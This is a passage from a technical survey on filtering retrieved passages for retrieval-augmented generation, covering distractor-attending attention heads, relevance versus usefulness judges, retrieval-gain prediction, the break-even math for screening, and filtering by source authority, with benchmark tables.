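4. A further group, the intrusion heads, does attend to the unrelated sentence. What these heads read there raises the scores of "Computers" and related words but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support mainly because the same heads now contribute less from the question itself.

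The third step has an exception, because the answer-seeking heads also attended strongly to a city named in a sentence that had nothing to do with capitals. A hard distractor usually contains a plausible answer of the right type, so these heads would probably attend to that too.

To confirm that avoiding the sentence isn't enough, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the sentence in all middle-layer heads. This raised the logit of the right answer by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without the sentence recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. So by the time the middle layers compute the answer, much of the interference no longer depends on attending directly to the sentence.

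A lower logit doesn't necessarily change the answer, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, short unrelated sentences lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they raised the right answer's logit. This helps explain why Mazuryk and colleagues found that random passages did little harm once the prompt was sensible.

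### Masking the intrusion heads

The researchers then selected about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that are important for using helpful passages. They blocked the selected heads from attending to the added context at the final position. The attention that would have gone there shifts to the rest of the prompt. If a head had given 20% of its attention to the context, its remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

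They chose the heads on simple factual prompts and tested the mask on four other tasks, two with arithmetic problems and two with passages. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking 20 heads, including some that also attend to helpful text, recovered only 31%.

HotpotQA is the closest of the four tasks to ordinary RAG. Each question needs two passages to answer. The table shows accuracy with only those two passages, and with eight added Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer.

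| Model | Supporting passages only | Eight paragraphs added | Eight added, ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 22% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42% | 18% | 38% |

The gains are large, but the losses they offset are unusually severe. The four models are small base models, and three of them showed no loss with two added paragraphs instead of eight. The 57% average recovery is also slightly uncertain. For PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the main results give a recovery of 63%, but a second tally in the appendix gives 45%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

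It is doubtful that the pathway explains these gains. Kukreja and colleagues did the circuit analysis on short prompts containing either an unrelated sentence of about 12 tokens or an unrelated paragraph of about 100. Masking the ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B raised the right answer's logit by only about 0.01 there. The assistant version of the model showed no clear benefit either, as the logit rose by 0.006 with the sentence and fell by 0.017 with the paragraph. The mask may help with eight Wikipedia paragraphs for some reason that doesn't show up on short prompts.

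The mask also doesn't distinguish useful passages from useless ones. It stops certain heads from reading any of the context and relies on the other heads to pick up the evidence. This worked well when the context was entirely helpful. But when the researchers put a helpful sentence and an unrelated one in the same short prompt, which is closer to what a retriever returns, masking a set of 20 intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. To avoid this, someone would have to mark the irrelevant part of the context, which is what a screening model is supposed to do.

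## Whether a judge should look for relevance or for usefulness to the generator

Most judges grade a passage on its relevance, or how well it matches what the question asks about. But a relevant passage doesn't always improve the answer, so some researchers want judges to look for usefulness, which is whether the passage improves a particular generator's answer. Many papers call this utility.

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?*, give the example of a question about why leaves change colour. Passages about leaves turning red and yellow in autumn, or about the tourists who come to see them, are relevant, but only a passage about the breakdown of chlorophyll explains the change. A careful relevance scale such as UMBRELA's already covers this case by giving a low grade to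 passages that lack the answer.

Relevance scales don't account for what the generator can answer without the passage or how well it can interpret the passage. A passage that states the answer makes no difference if the generator would have given that answer anyway. A generator may also fail to use a passage that a person would find clear. For example, it can get the colour of Napoleon's horse from "The Emperor rode his usual grey" only if it links "the Emperor" to Napoleon and "grey" to a horse.

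A relevant passage can even make the answer worse. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who has won the most NBA MVP awards. Without any passages, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It answered wrongly when given a relevant passage that contained the phrase "the award a record six times" but not the player's name.

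William Cooper distinguished relevance from usefulness in 1971, but search research mostly aimed for relevance because usefulness to a person is hard to observe, according to *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate usefulness to a searcher from signals such as how long they spent on a page. Usefulness to a generator is easier to measure, because a researcher can run the generator with and without a passage and compare both answers with a reference answer. A judge in a working system has no reference answer, so it has to guess whether a passage will help.

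### Asking a model for the useful passages

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked models to pick out useful passages for questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and MS MARCO, which is based on Bing's search logs. Each question came with ten passages in random order. At least one was the annotated evidence. The rest were false passages, distractors from near the top of a search, and less relevant passages from near the bottom of its top 100.

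The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model) the whole list of passages and asked it to select either the relevant ones or the useful ones. The table gives the precision and recall of its selections, treating the annotated evidence as the correct selection.

| Dataset | Precision, asked for relevance | Precision, asked for usefulness | Recall, asked for relevance | Recall, asked for usefulness |
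|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37% | 57% | 74% | 73% |
| HotpotQA | 70% | 77% | 47% | 47% |
| MS MARCO | 33% | 37% | 85% | 64% |

On Natural Questions, asking ChatGPT for useful passages instead of relevant ones removed a lot of noise and almost no evidence. One question was when Britain's Right to Buy scheme started. When asked for relevant passages, ChatGPT selected the right one along with a distractor and a false passage, and then answered 1979. When asked for useful passages, it selected only the right one and correctly answered 1980.

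However, the false passages in that dataset were easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues made them by swapping the answer for another name or number, sometimes of the wrong type, so the false passage about Right to Buy mentioned the "Housing Act Gibraltar". For MS MARCO, ChatGPT wrote the false passages itself, and they read naturally. On that dataset, asking for usefulness raised precision by only 4 points and lowered recall by more than 21. Some of the improvement on Natural Questions may therefore come from noticing nonsensical substitutions.

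Prompts asking for relevance and for usefulness can be worded almost identically. *AuthorityBench* (2026), which is mainly about judging the authority of sources, has one prompt that asks for each document's relevance on a scale from 0 to 9, and another that asks for its utility and explains that the document should also be "useful in generating a correct, reasonable, and perfect answer". Neither prompt includes information about the generator's knowledge.

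ChatGPT was much more selective when given the whole list of passages (listwise judging) than when given one passage at a time (pointwise judging). In pointwise judging on Natural Questions, it accepted 93% of the evidence, but only 22% of the passages it accepted were evidence. Most of the smaller models accepted nearly every passage. But listwise judging depends on the order of the passages. ChatGPT did worse when the evidence was in the middle of the list than when it was near either end.

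### Drafting an answer first

The most helpful addition to the prompt was a request to answer the question before judging the passages. This answer, called a pseudo-answer because nobody has checked it, improved ChatGPT's pointwise and listwise judgements on the Natural Questions dataset. Asking ChatGPT to reason before it selected passages from the list lowered the F1 of its selections, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 11.8%.

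Zhang and colleagues suggest that the draft answer implicitly defines usefulness for the model. If the question is what colour Napoleon's horse was, a judge that has drafted "grey" only needs to check whether each passage supports that answer. The servant's memoir does, but the passage about Napoleon's love of riding doesn't.

The draft may be wrong. If the judge drafts "jet black" because of the travel site, it will tend to keep the one false passage and reject the evidence. Pseudo-answers should therefore work best on questions the judge can already answer fairly well, but those questions need screening least.

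The study then tested whether better selection led to better answers. This time the models received the top ten search results for each question from Natural Questions, whether or not these included the evidence. They selected passages listwise and answered from their selection. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B |
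|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 12.4 |
| All ten | 46.5 | 21.5 |
| Selected for relevance | 47.3 | 21.5 |
| Selected for usefulness | 47.7 | 24.1 |
| Selected for usefulness, vote over ten shuffles | 49.5 | 25.4 |
| Annotated evidence only | 66.4 | 34.7 |

Asking for usefulness instead of relevance raised ChatGPT's score by only 0.4 points. ChatGPT gained more from shuffling the list of passages ten times and keeping those it selected most often, which reduces the effect of order. Vicuna 13B, the weaker model, gained 2.6 points from the change in criterion. Both models still scored far lower than they did with the annotated evidence, partly because the search didn't always find it.

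Newer evidence also suggests that a simple question about relevance can be enough. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that judging each document's relevance once gave better average results across five models than unfiltered retrieval did, on every benchmark. Repeating the judgement brought no reliable benefit.

A judge can also check whether a passage supports an answer, regardless of what the generator knows, which is a criterion somewhere between relevance and usefulness. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) used this criterion to filter passages for 18 of the long requests from TREC 2025. For each passage the filter removed, a control removed another with the same human relevance grade and a similar rank and length. Two annotators read 15 passages that the filter had kept and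 the control had removed, and both found evidence in 14 of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that checking for support can keep evidence that filtering by relevance grades alone could remove.

### Usefulness to one particular model

Hengran Zhang, who led the 2024 study, later worked with some of the same colleagues on whether a passage that is useful to one model is also useful to another. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness of a passage *d* to a model *L* on a question *q* as

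u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

L(q, d) is the model's response when it gets only that passage, and L(q, ∅) is its closed-book response. Acc is 1 if the response contains a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A passage counts as useful if *u* is above zero.

Suppose a model doesn't know the colour of Napoleon's horse but does know that Paris is the capital of France. The definition then gives these values:

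| Question | Passage | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the horse (unknown) | states the colour, and the model uses it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour of the horse (unknown) | states the colour, but the model misreads it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour of the horse (unknown) | describes Napoleon's love of riding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of France (known) | names Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 |
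| Capital of France (known) | convinces the model that it is Lyon | 1 | 0 | −1 |

No passage can be useful for a known question, however good it is. The best it can do is no harm.

Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B with reasoning mode turned off. They tested each of the top 20 search results on its own. On three datasets, they also tested the passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

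| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Top 20 | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Top 20 and the human-chosen passages | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| Human-chosen passages only | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Only those of the top 20 that were useful to the model | 76.2% | 78.4% |

Adding the top 20 passages to the human-chosen ones lowered Llama's score by 9 points and Qwen3 32B's by 6, so the extra passages did harm even when the evidence was present.

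The last row is an upper bound on what a judge could achieve by assessing each passage separately, because the researchers picked the passages using the reference answers, which a real judge wouldn't have. If Llama already knew the answer, no passage counted as useful, so it presumably received none and answered correctly again. If it didn't know, every passage in its set had already led it to the correct answer when given alone. The 76.2% is therefore roughly the share of questions that Llama either knew or could answer from a single passage in the top 20.

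This also makes the comparison with the human annotators uneven. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the human-chosen passages that were useful to Llama, adding no others, its accuracy rose from 70.5% to 77.0%. Most of the improvement probably came from known questions, where the annotators' passages had sometimes caused Llama to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Useful passages did not transfer well between models. Qwen3 8B scored 74.6% on Natural Questions with the passages useful to it, but only 55.0% with those useful to Llama, which was worse than the 58.4% it scored with its unfiltered top 20 passages.

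Part of this gap follows from the definition of usefulness. Llama could answer 36% of the questions without a passage, compared with 25% for Qwen3 8B. When Llama can answer a question without a passage, no passage counts as useful to it, so its set for that question is empty even if Qwen needs a passage. The low score therefore doesn't show that Qwen would have had difficulty using passages that helped Llama.

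Some evidence suggests that a passage's usefulness also depends on how well the model can read it. The human-chosen passages that helped a model tended to have lower perplexity than those that didn't, meaning their wording was more predictable to the model. The two larger Qwen models also made better use of human-chosen passages on questions they couldn't answer unaided. But the perplexity result is only a correlation, so difficult wording may not be why the other passages didn't help.

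### How well models find what is useful to them

Zhang and colleagues turned these measurements into a benchmark called SpecUBench. It covers the three datasets above, two datasets of multi-step questions, and FEVER, in which the model checks whether claims are true. A judge receives the top 20 passages and must select those that are useful to itself. The prompt asks for passages that help produce a correct answer and contain information new to the model. The table shows the overall F1 of each method.

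| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 45.9 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Pointwise with a pseudo-answer | 47.4 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 43.9 |
| Listwise | 48.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
| Listwise with a pseudo-answer | 49.8 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 50.8 |

The best F1 scores were between about 50 and 54. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 54 would mean that the model found just over half of its useful passages and that nearly half of the passages it selected were not useful. Pseudo-answers helped pointwise judges more than listwise ones, likely because the pseudo-answers were based on all 20 passages, which a listwise judge could already see.

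These scores also overstate how well the judges did, because they exclude every question with no useful passages, including all the known ones. The judge should have selected nothing for those questions, but every method selected too many passages, and the listwise methods did worst. So the models didn't reliably leave out passages that repeated information they already had, even though the prompt asked for new information.

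Ranking passages worked better. The retriever's order had an nDCG@5 of 52.3 (a perfect order scores 100) for Llama. Asking Llama to rank the passages, with a pseudo-answer as a guide, raised the score to 60.4. Another method shows the model one passage at a time and measures the probability it gives to the pseudo-answer, p(a | q, d). This method reached 61.3 for Llama, though asking for a ranking was slightly better for all three Qwen models.

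The probability method did best on the trivia questions, where the models' pseudo-answers were more often right. That fits the concern that a wrong pseudo-answer misleads the judge.

Ranking passages by how much attention Llama gave them while it wrote its answer scored 38.2, far below the score for the retriever's order. A passage can attract attention without contributing to the right answer, as Kukreja and colleagues found when they examined the heads that attend to unrelated text.

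The next table shows how these choices affected the accuracy of the final answers over all six datasets. Both listwise methods use a pseudo-answer.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's top 20 | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| The model's own listwise selection from those 20 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Retriever's top 5 | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Top 5 in the model's own listwise ranking | 59.1% | 60.8% |
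| Top 5 by attention | 50.2% | 55.8% |

Listwise selection improved accuracy by only 0.8 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Pointwise selection lowered Llama's accuracy to 57.5%. Most of that loss came from FEVER, where the model's accuracy on claims it couldn't judge unaided fell from 69.3% to 56.7%. Pointwise selection helped slightly on four of the five question-answering datasets.

Selection did almost nothing to protect answers the models already knew. When Llama received the top 20 passages, it wrongly answered 14.6% of the Natural Questions items it had answered correctly without passages. When it chose its own passages by listwise selection, it got 14.3% wrong. On 2WikiQA, one of the multi-step datasets, it got 37.2% wrong with the top 20 passages and 37.9% wrong after selection. Some of its correct answers without passages on 2WikiQA may have been lucky guesses, but the passages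 still seem to have misled it fairly often.

The models often did best with a stronger model's selection. On 2WikiQA, Llama's accuracy was 36.4% with its own selection and 41.3% with Qwen3 32B's. On the other five datasets, the best selection by another model improved on Llama's own by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues call this a universal trend, which is a little too strong. On MS MARCO, for example, Qwen3 14B did best with the selection by the smaller Qwen3 8B, though by a very small margin.

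They conclude that models mostly judge whether a passage would be useful in general, and can't determine whether it would help them in particular. The generator therefore has no special advantage in judging the passages retrieved for it. A stronger model will usually choose better, even without access to the generator's knowledge.

### Passages that help only together

The definition of usefulness tests passages one at a time, so it doesn't fit questions that need several. Take the question of where the painter of a certain portrait was born. One passage names the painter and another gives the painter's birthplace. If the model needs both, neither changes its answer alone, so each has a usefulness of 0. Together they raise its accuracy from 0 to 1. A better measure for such questions is what a passage *d* adds to the set *D* that the model already has:

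u(d | D; L, q) = Acc(L(q, D ∪ {d})) − Acc(L(q, D))

Once the model has the passage naming the painter, the passage about the birthplace has a usefulness of 1. The drawback is that there are far more sets than passages, since twenty passages form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, measured how much a passage's role matters. For each multi-step question, they gave generators a distractor along with either the passage that stated the answer or a linking passage, such as the one that names the painter. Both pairs contained exactly one passage that annotators had marked as evidence, but their effects on answer F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, differed by 23 to 49 points.

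A judge could learn these roles. In *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, Jain and Garimella (2025) had an advanced reasoning model answer multi-step questions and recorded the order in which it used the passages. They trained a small model on these records to score each passage, taking the other passages into account. They report that its scores led to better rankings and better answers than relevance scores did.

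Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores combinations of passages. They also point out that a passage can be worth keeping even if it changes no answer. A company may want its system to cite a document for every claim. If the generator already knows the answer, the supporting document has a usefulness of 0, but the user still needs it to check the answer. A judge that removed such documents would be a bad choice for this system.

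### Predicting the gain from retrieval

Several recent studies try to predict the gain from a whole set of passages, defined as the generator's score with the passages minus its closed-book score. A system that could predict this gain could ignore the search results for questions where they would lower the score.

Relevance is a weak predictor of how useful passages are to the generator. Tian and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the top two passages for each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and compared the actual gain from the passages with various estimates of their relevance. The best estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the gain, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Combining relevance with other signals, such as the passages' perplexity and readability, raised the correlation to at most 0.26, even when the predictor could also use the model's confidence in its finished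 answer.

The same signals predicted answer quality better, with correlations of up to 0.40. The gain is harder to predict because it also depends on whether the model could have answered without the passages.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, did considerably better by training models on the gain itself. They defined it as a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

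gain = log(quality with passages / quality without passages)

A small model scores quality by comparing the generated answer with the reference answer. The generators were Falcon 3 10B and Llama 3.1 8B, each given the top five passages. Retrieval helped on average, but for Falcon with BM25, it made the answer worse on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions.

The table shows how closely four kinds of predictor matched the real gain. The ranges cover three datasets, two retrievers, both generators and three measures of quality.

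| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the real gain |
|---|---|
| The question alone | about 0 to 0.1 in most cases |
| The question and the passages, read by a small trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The generator's internal state before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The question, the passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The predictor in the last row is the most accurate, but it requires the generator to write two answers to every question. The predictor based on the generator's internal state takes less compute. The generator processes the question twice, once with the passages and once without. A small trained component then uses the generator's final internal vectors to predict the quality of each answer before the generator writes anything. In a test on TriviaQA, letting the generator write the first eight tokens of each answer made the predictions almost as accurate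 as they were with both full answers.

Dado and colleagues then used the passages only when the predicted gain was positive. The next table shows the results for Falcon with BM25, graded by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. The third row gives a range because they trained the predictor on three measures of quality.

| When the system uses the passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
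| Never | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| When the internal state predicts a gain | 0.496–0.501 | 0.528–0.530 | 0.781–0.782 |
| Whenever they really improve the answer | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

The predictor achieved about a quarter to a third of the possible improvement on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but less than a tenth on HotpotQA. The benefit was generally smaller with a dense retriever, which returns less noise than BM25.

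This approach can keep retrieved passages from spoiling an answer the generator would get right without them, which the judges on SpecUBench couldn't do. But it accepts or rejects all five passages together, so it can't remove one bad passage from a good set. It also needs access to the generator's internal state, and the researchers trained it on 24,000 questions with reference answers for each dataset.

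A developer who is choosing a retriever only needs to know the average gain. Wang and colleagues estimate this without running the generator on every retriever's results. They measure how much the generator's score changes when all its passages support the answer (G₊) and when all of them are misleading (G₋). They then check what share *ρ* of a retriever's results are supportive, and predict

average gain = ρ · G₊ + (1 − ρ) · G₋

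Suppose supportive passages raise the score by 50 points and misleading ones lower it by 5. If 60% of a retriever's results are supportive and the rest are misleading, the predicted gain is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 5 = 28 points. These two effects on the generator's score are the same for every retriever, so testing another one doesn't require generating new answers.

For 14 retrieval set-ups on HotpotQA, these predictions were off by an average of 2.75 points. They required 96 generated answers, while testing each set-up directly would have required 480. The method also correctly predicted whether retrieval was worthwhile in all 14 cases, but many of these decisions were probably easy, since ordinary retrieval on HotpotQA can raise the score by 30 points or more. When more answers could be generated, testing each retriever directly was about as accurate.

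The simple formula was less accurate in later tests on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with an average error of 8.3 points. A version that distinguishes linking passages from passages that state the answer reduced the error to 2.8 points.

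## When screening raises the accuracy of the final answer

Removing a distractor usually raises a generator's accuracy by a few points, but removing the only passage that contains the answer can lower it by forty points or more. Screening therefore raises accuracy overall only if the judge keeps nearly all the evidence.

### How much evidence a judge can afford to lose

Take a question for which the search returned one answer passage and one hard distractor. The judge keeps the answer passage with probability *s* and removes the distractor with probability *t*. If its errors are independent, the generator receives one of four prompts:

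| What the judge leaves | Probability | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer passage only | s·t | A = 80.6% |
| Both passages | s·(1 − t) | B = 73.9% |
| Nothing | (1 − s)·t | C = 36.2% |
| The distractor only | (1 − s)·(1 − t) | D = 12.8% |

Multiplying each accuracy by its probability and adding up the results gives the accuracy after screening:

s[t·A + (1 − t)·B] + (1 − s)[t·C + (1 − t)·D]

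Without screening, the generator gets both passages and its accuracy is B. Screening therefore pays when

s > (B − Y) / (X − Y)

where X = t·A + (1 − t)·B is the accuracy when the answer passage survives, and Y = t·C + (1 − t)·D is the accuracy when it doesn't.

If the judge removes every hard distractor (t = 1), the threshold is (73.9 − 36.2) / (80.6 − 36.2), or about 0.85. Even this judge would lower accuracy if it deleted more than 15% of the answer passages. A judge that misses some distractors has less room for error:

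| Share of hard distractors removed (t) | Share of answer passages it must keep (s) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 98% |

The last row is roughly what a generator could expect from screening its own passages, since it accepts more than 80% of hard distractors.

In Yu and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 8B kept roughly 77% of relevant passages and rejected about 72% of irrelevant ones. At those rates, accuracy would fall from 73.9% to 67.4%. The real loss would probably be larger, because hard distractors are more difficult to reject than the average irrelevant passage.

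All four accuracies are for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, but they come from different experiments, so the result is only illustrative. A and B are from the test by Amiraz and colleagues that added one distractor to an answer passage, and C is a closed-book score from Zhang and colleagues. D is from the training study by Amiraz and colleagues, in which the model received five passages instead of one, none containing the answer. D has little effect on the threshold in the last row, which would fall only from 0.98 to 0.97 if the distractor did no harm compared with an empty prompt (D = 36.2).

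The closed-book score matters much more. If the generator could answer 60% of the questions without retrieved passages and nothing else changed, a judge that removed every distractor would need to keep only 67% of the answer passages.

When the search finds no answer passage, the judge has no evidence to delete. Removing the distractor moves accuracy from D towards C if the prompt lets the generator answer from memory. With these figures the gain could be up to 23 points, though the low value of D probably exaggerates it. A judge could therefore make answers worse after successful searches and better after failed ones, and its average effect would depend on how often the search succeeds.

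### Tests with the filter on and off

Several studies have compared the same generator with and without a model that filters its passages, and most report small gains. On SpecUBench, for example, letting a model choose from the top 20 passages raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

MAIN-RAG, the training-free system that drops documents that score below average, did somewhat better. Chang and colleagues also tested a lenient version, which drops only documents that score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would remove about 7% of documents, or one or two out of twenty. The table shows accuracy on two sets of factual questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions.

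| Generator and benchmark | Ordinary RAG | Standard filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 69.4% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 55.5% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 57.1% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 73.1% | 74.1% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 55.6% | 61.9% | 57.2% |

On TriviaQA and PopQA, the lenient filter was almost as good as the standard one, although it must have removed far fewer documents. Both versions also put the highest-scoring documents first, which probably accounts for much of the gain on these benchmarks. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order of the filtered documents, Mistral's accuracy on PopQA fell to 53.5%, below that of ordinary RAG.

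Removing documents seems to have mattered more on ARC-Challenge. Llama 3 scored 58.8% there with no documents and 55.6% with them, so retrieval lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. With the standard filter, retrieval instead raised accuracy by 3 points, while the lenient filter recovered only half of the loss.

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) tested removal more fairly by ranking the documents with the same specially trained reranker whether or not any were removed. Answers were better when the system dropped documents that scored below 0.2 than when it kept the whole ranked list. Removing documents can therefore help even after a good reranker has ordered them.

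Results from Iratni and colleagues' system suggest how much a better judge could add. On MuSiQue, having Mistral Nemo choose the passages raised exact match from 0.177 to 0.199. An ideal reranker, which always put the annotated evidence first, raised it to 0.216, so Mistral Nemo achieved a little over half of the possible gain. In another test, where the prompt always contained all the evidence, cutting the prompt from five passages to only the ones needed raised exact match from 0.481 to 0.564.

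Filtering can also lower accuracy, as when Mistral Nemo set the number of passages to keep and when Yoran and colleagues applied a strict filter to multi-step questions. In both cases the filter probably discarded too much evidence, as the break-even calculation would predict.

### Screening for a strong generator

Most of these generators are small or old. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, included much stronger ones. They first had medical students check the top 16 passages for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the information a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. One search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used them in its answer.

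The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of these judgements to reply "Yes" or "No" to each passage. The trained model reached an F1 of 0.62 against the human judgements, compared with 0.52 for the same model without training and 0.44 for the larger GPT-4o.

The filter read the top 256 passages, and the generator received up to 32 of those it kept. With such a long list, passages from further down can replace the ones the filter rejects. If the filter rejected every passage, the generator answered without any.

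Kim and colleagues combined this filter with a better search query, taken from the generator's first attempt at an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each set-up gained or lost compared with the same model without retrieval. The exam questions come from five public benchmarks, and the clinical cases come from a medical journal.

| Generator | Exam questions, ordinary RAG | Exam questions, new query and filter | Clinical cases, ordinary RAG | Clinical cases, new query and filter |
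|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the clinical cases by 5 points, so bad passages can lower the score of even a strong generator. The new query and the filter together recovered 4 of those points, nearly as much as they added for Llama 3.1 8B. But GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two top performers among the nine models tested, both did best with no passages.

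Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned most of what medical textbooks and journals contain about these questions. That wouldn't apply to a new guideline or a patient's own records, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine. The table also doesn't show the effect of the filter separately from that of the new query, but in further tests with the two Llama models, each helped, and the combination worked best overall.

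### False passages that pass a relevance check

Judging passages by relevance does little to filter out false ones on the right subject. *AuthorityBench* tested this with 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, where unreliable websites often give wrong answers. One question was whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic says it causes no problems, while some lifestyle blogs claim it hinders digestion.

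A confident blog post on this exact question matches it at least as well as the clinic's page does, just as the travel site that describes Napoleon's horse as jet black matches a question about the horse's color.

The researchers collected ten web pages for each question, deliberately mixing prominent and obscure sites. A model scored all ten pages together in one list for relevance, usefulness (after drafting a pseudo-answer) or the authority of the source, and the generator received the highest-scoring pages. When scoring authority, the model saw only the web address. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers when the generator received five pages.

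| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Authority was the only filtering criterion that raised accuracy for all five models, by 13 to 16 points. Filtering by relevance lowered accuracy for four of the five, whether the generator received one, three or five pages, and filtering by usefulness had mixed results. These figures contradict the researchers' conclusion that every filter helped.

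These differences call for some caution. Without a filter, the models barely beat guessing, which would get about half of the yes/no questions right. With 120 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be luck. The scores with three and five pages are identical in 11 of 15 comparisons, which is surprising if the generator really read the two extra pages. The web address was also unusually informative, because the researchers chose topics with unreliable websites and mixed the sources on purpose.

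Still, the address has an advantage as evidence because persuasive text can't change it. A separate test compared models' rankings of websites by authority with PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a site. When Qwen3 8B scored a list of sites by name alone, the rank correlation was 0.67. It fell to 0.29 when the model also received text from each site.

Authority doesn't help a judge choose between passages that all come from one source, such as a company's internal documents. PageRank can also underrate a good specialist site, and a well-known site can have an outdated page. A judge could consider both relevance and authority, but this experiment tested each criterion separately.

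### What screening costs

Pointwise screening repeats the instructions and the question for every passage. Suppose each passage has about 130 tokens, and the instructions and question add another 300. Judging 20 passages then takes 8,600 tokens, about three times as many as a generator would need to read all 20 in one prompt. MAIN-RAG needs more computation because it also drafts an answer from each document. With 20 documents, it makes 41 calls per question. The medical filter makes 256, but each needs only a short reply from a small model.

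Screening longer items takes much more computation. *Signals and Queries* (2026) reports that using a language model to decide which of 36 policies were relevant to a conversation took 36 calls and about 69,000 prompt tokens for every user message. The paper's alternative compares the message with each policy using embeddings and small trained classifiers, which requires no language model calls while the user waits. The classifiers were less precise than the language model, so a system could use them to discard clearly irrelevant policies and have the language model judge the rest.

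Making many calls need not cause a long delay, because a system can judge all the passages at the same time. The delay depends on how many steps must run one after another. MAIN-RAG has three such steps, for the drafts, the judgements and the final answer, while a listwise judge adds only one step before the final answer.

*Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proposes calling the language model only for questions where reranking looks worthwhile. For its slowest questions, it estimates a delay of about 400 milliseconds without the call and 1,400 with it. The estimate is rough because the study assumed that the call takes a second and did not measure it.

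### Judging all the passages together

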